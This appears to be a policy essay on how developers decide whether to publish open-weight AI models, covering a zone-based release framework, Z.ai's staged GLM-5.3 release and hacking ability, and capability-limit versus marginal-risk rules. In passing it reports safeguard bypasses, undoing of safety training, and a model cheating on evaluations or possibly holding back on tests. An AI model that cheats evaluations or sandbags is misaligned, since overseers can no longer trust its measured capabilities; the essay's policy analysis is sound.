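The developer then places the model in one of three zones. A green model can be released with open weights only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after other people alter the model. A yellow model is tolerable only with protective measures, so the developer restricts access or widens it in stages. A red model has crossed a "red line", meaning an unacceptable outcome in a field such as hacking or biological threats. The developer suspends its release while reassessing it. If the developer discovers the problem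 after publication, it can only help others defend themselves.

The yellow zone is the hardest to manage. Developers of closed models handle intermediate risks with customer checks, filters and monitoring, but these don't come with downloaded weights, and others can often cheaply undo the model's safety training. A developer that eventually wants to publish a yellow-zone model therefore has to wait for something to change, such as defences improving or tests showing that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

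The developer could also leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Concordia AI and Z.ai consider this one of the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. However, a user may be able to supply the missing information.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can let vetted outside experts use the model on its own computers or let approved users download copies. Allowing downloads is much riskier because a single leak makes the weights public. If fifty recipients are each 99.9% reliable, the chance of a leak is about 5%, by the same calculation Nevo applied to employees.

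The framework keeps the worst-case assumption about capability, since developers are supposed to judge what the best-equipped team could extract from the weights. But none of its dimensions requires them to estimate how many people would try to cause harm.

Concordia AI and Z.ai list many benefits of release, including outside scrutiny, privacy, better service for speakers of less common languages and a wider distribution of power. They count help to defenders as part of resilience, and they tell developers to weigh added benefit against added risk when choosing how to release a model. Benefits matter mainly in the yellow zone, where the developer chooses between forms of access. A model that crosses a red line stays unpublished however useful it would be, and a green model doesn't need the benefits to justify its release.

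Marginal risk is used mostly to decide how much testing a model needs. Models that exceed the best closed models get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, those about level with them get standard tests, and those well behind get lighter ones. This comparison can be too lenient, because a model slightly behind the best closed models may be far ahead of anything that people can use without safeguards.

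Monitoring after release is a weak point for any of these rules. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as one developer's acknowledgment that the methods are underdeveloped. They suggest looking for indirect signs, such as abuse of similar closed services and altered copies on public hosting sites. These signs would also be among the few available clues to how many people want to misuse a model.

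### Whether to count help to safety research

A rule that weighs benefits needs some limit on which benefits count. For example, open weights let researchers outside the big companies study how models work and how to keep them under control. Someone who thinks much more powerful AI could escape human control might conclude that this research outweighs even a large number of deaths from misuse.

Suppose publishing a model would cause 10,000 deaths on average by helping terrorists, but would also lead to research that reduced the chance of a later AI disaster killing a billion people. Reducing that chance by one in 100,000 would offset the deaths. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so a developer that believed in the benefit could justify almost any release. An opponent who thought open weights speed up dangerous AI development could use similar numbers to argue against almost any release.

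The argument is more useful for comparing forms of access. If outside researchers can already get full access to a model under supervision, publishing it adds much less to their work. The balance may also reverse as models improve, because publishing a model that could greatly accelerate AI research might lead to the feared systems sooner. Even if the calculation favoured release, people could reasonably object to one company deciding alone to impose thousands of expected deaths on everyone else.

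Concordia AI and Z.ai count safety research as a benefit of open weights but leave the risk of losing control of AI out of their analysis, because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. A developer following them would weigh the research benefit without considering that publication might increase the risk.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai tried a staged release before it helped write the framework, which cites the company's GLM-5.3 as an example. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and that only selected security partners could use the model during that time, in controlled environments. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* adds that verified users would also get access to the most sensitive security functions.

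Baptista and Chen compare the arrangement to Anthropic's Project Glasswing. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. But people who run the weights on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

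GLM-5.3 shows why developers should test for the worst case. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made it entirely by further training GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public. Another well-funded team could have attempted something similar. Tests of GLM-5.2 as released would not have shown how good at hacking it could become with more training.

Once Z.ai published the weights, its restrictions on who could use the model no longer mattered. The delay did not make the model less capable, so its benefit depended mainly on how well defenders used the time. At the rate open-source maintainers patched the flaws from Project Glasswing, they could complete about 40 patches in two weeks. Glasswing's partners had about four months with Mythos Preview before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

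Anthropic published its warning on 29 September. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious people, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

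The exploit count is more informative than the bypass rate. A high bypass rate shows that the safeguards would barely slow down a casual user, but better safeguards might not have stopped a determined team with the weights. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a recent finding that no current method withstands every attempt to tamper with an open model. The complaint about lax safeguards is therefore largely an objection to publishing the weights at all.

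A capability limit set below Mythos Preview's level would have blocked GLM-5.3. The result of a marginal rule depends on the baseline. Closed models had been able to build complete exploits since April, so the release did little to advance the frontier. But Kimi K3, the leading open model in July, had produced no full exploits in the British and American tests, so GLM-5.3 was a large step up for an attacker who couldn't get past a closed model's filters. Under the framework's standard, Z.ai would have had to show that the risk was broadly acceptable even for altered copies. Anthropic's results make that difficult to show unless attackers could already get equivalent help elsewhere.

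### What the critics dispute

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models and generally defends them, doubted that the danger was showing up in practice. On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

This is weak evidence in favour of the release. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* had compared using a closed frontier model to hiding in a panopticon, since the provider could later expose an attacker's methods and targets. Open weights remove that risk for attackers, along with much of the evidence that would connect an attack to a model. Suppose somebody thought there was a 50% chance that attackers would use GLM-5.3 for something serious in its first month, and a 20% chance that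 investigators would publicly identify the model if they did. A month without any such report should lower the 50% only to about 44%. Attackers were interested in open tools. In the week that Z.ai announced the model, according to Axios, researchers at the security firm Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

By the end of the month, so many critical software flaws had come to light that people were calling it "Black October", and Lambert was questioning his own position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, but he also thought that the strain on emergency responders "seems like the system working". The disclosures don't settle the argument about GLM-5.3, because they show that people are finding flaws faster, but not whether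 attackers exploited them first or which models anyone used.

Lambert had raised two other objections when critics of open weights responded to Mythos. According to the summary in 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he objected that these critics treated the gap between open and closed models as fixed, and that they assumed anyone with the weights could match a model's real performance without the necessary computing power and software. He is right that weights alone are not a working hacking system. But Jaeho Lee's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3 cost only about $1,000 each, so money is a small obstacle for at least some kinds of hacking. Expertise may be a larger one, since a novice with the same budget might have failed. The objection about the gap is a good reason not to write a fixed number of months into a release rule.

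Other critics emphasise the benefits to defenders. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs and that its low cost should make it "a boon for defensive security work", traeai reports. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, written in July after the break-in at Hugging Face, claims more broadly that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". Anthropic agrees that defenders gain something. The disagreement is over whether attackers gain more, which can't be determined from one company's experience with bug-hunting or from a bypass rate.

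According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. That benefit would exist even if nobody misused a model, so a release rule that considers only attackers and defenders will leave it out.

### Two invented releases

Suppose a developer has two models ready to publish. Model A is very good at biology. It would raise each of two expert groups' chance of a successful attack from 5% to 8%, but so would a model that anyone can already download. Model B would not help these groups, but it would make it easy for people without technical skill to extort money with faked images, and victims have few defences. In a year, 3,000 people would try this, and the model would raise each person's chance of success from 2% to 10%.

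If the developer refuses to publish any model that would give an expert group more than a 7% chance of success, it will withhold Model A and publish Model B. Publishing Model B would add 240 successful extortions a year, whereas withholding Model A would prevent no attacks, because the groups can already reach 8% without it.

| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No serious help to expert groups | Block | Publish |
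| No serious help to attackers in any tier | Block | Block |
| No large increase in harm over the baseline | Publish | Block |
| Benefits must exceed the added harm | Publish if it has any benefit | Block unless the benefits outweigh 240 extortions a year |

A capability-only rule can avoid the mistake over Model B by considering what every tier could do, and some company policies describe novices as well as experts. The mistake over Model A would remain, because tiers contain no information about other models. Under the zones, Model B would probably be yellow, since weak defences mean low resilience. The developer could then hold it back while image-hosting sites learned to detect its output. The zones might still block Model A, because a red line applies even if an equivalent model is already public.

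The case for publishing Model A is weaker than it looks in the table. If an equivalent model is already available, ordinary users gain little from another one, unless it is cheaper or better at something harmless. The result also depends on the two models being almost exactly equal. Suppose Model A actually gives each expert group an 8.5% chance of success, one successful attack does as much damage as 10,000 extortions, and publication does as much good as preventing 50 extortions. The release would then add 0.01 attacks, equivalent to 100 extortions, and do more harm than good. The harms would equal the benefits if the two models' success rates differed by a quarter of a percentage point. No trial so far could detect a difference anywhere near that small.

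### In defence of a simple rule

The decision under a fuller rule can depend on a quarter of a percentage point that nobody can measure, so a developer might prefer a cruder rule that it can apply. Outsiders can also check a capability limit by repeating a test, which isn't possible for an estimate of how many people want to start an epidemic. An auditor with access to the model can run the test before release, and anyone with the weights can repeat it afterwards.

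A simple limit is also harder to bend under commercial pressure. KrASIA reported that by late June, Z.ai's shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, partly because of enthusiasm for GLM-5.2. A company in that position has strong reasons to view its next release favorably. To estimate the harm from a release, it might multiply the number of people who would try to cause harm, the share of them able to run the model, the added chance of success, the damage from each attack, and the share of that damage that defenders would fail to prevent. If it sets each of these five figures just 20% too low, its estimate falls to about a third of what it would have been (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Ordinary optimism could lower the figures this much without any dishonesty, and each one would still look reasonable to a reviewer.

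Under the simple rule, the developer also doesn't have to guess at motives. Treating every capable person as an attacker gives absurd forecasts, but a defender of the rule can reply that it isn't a forecast, just as a speed limit doesn't assume that everyone who drives faster will crash. The reply is fair, but whoever sets a speed limit still considers how often people crash. Whoever sets a capability limit likewise has to consider how often people would misuse a model, or there would be no reason to choose one limit over another. That person makes the guess once, when writing the rule, so the developer doesn't have to make it at each release. This is an improvement if the person writing the rule has less at stake than the developer.

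Capability is harder to check than it sounds, however. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but Axios reports that it trailed both on ExploitBench, so whether it had passed the closed frontier depended on the test. Scores also depend on how the test is run. Z.ai explains on the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, that it gave credit on ExploitBench for every ability the model showed in any of three revisions of a task. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security firm Irregular found the model breaking its instructions in some evaluations. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, while a model that recognises a test and holds back will look less capable. Disputes about capability are still easier to resolve than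 disputes about motive, because both sides can run the test again under agreed conditions.

Companies can abandon simple rules too, and some already have policies that let them relax their safeguards when a competitor does. But outsiders can see when a company raises a published limit from 7% to 9%, whereas they may never notice if it quietly lowers its estimate of how many users are hostile.

A developer could get some of the advantages of both approaches by using the capability limit to trigger a review. The limit would have to cover help to novices as well as experts, and models below it could be released without further justification. To release a model above it, the developer would have to show a reviewer with no stake in the release that the model adds little to what attackers can already do, or that its benefits are worth the added harm. Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework already has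 early-warning "yellow lines" that could serve as the trigger, but it leaves the release decision with the developer. The review might delay a redundant model like Model A by a few weeks, but its users would lose little because they could download the equivalent model in the meantime.
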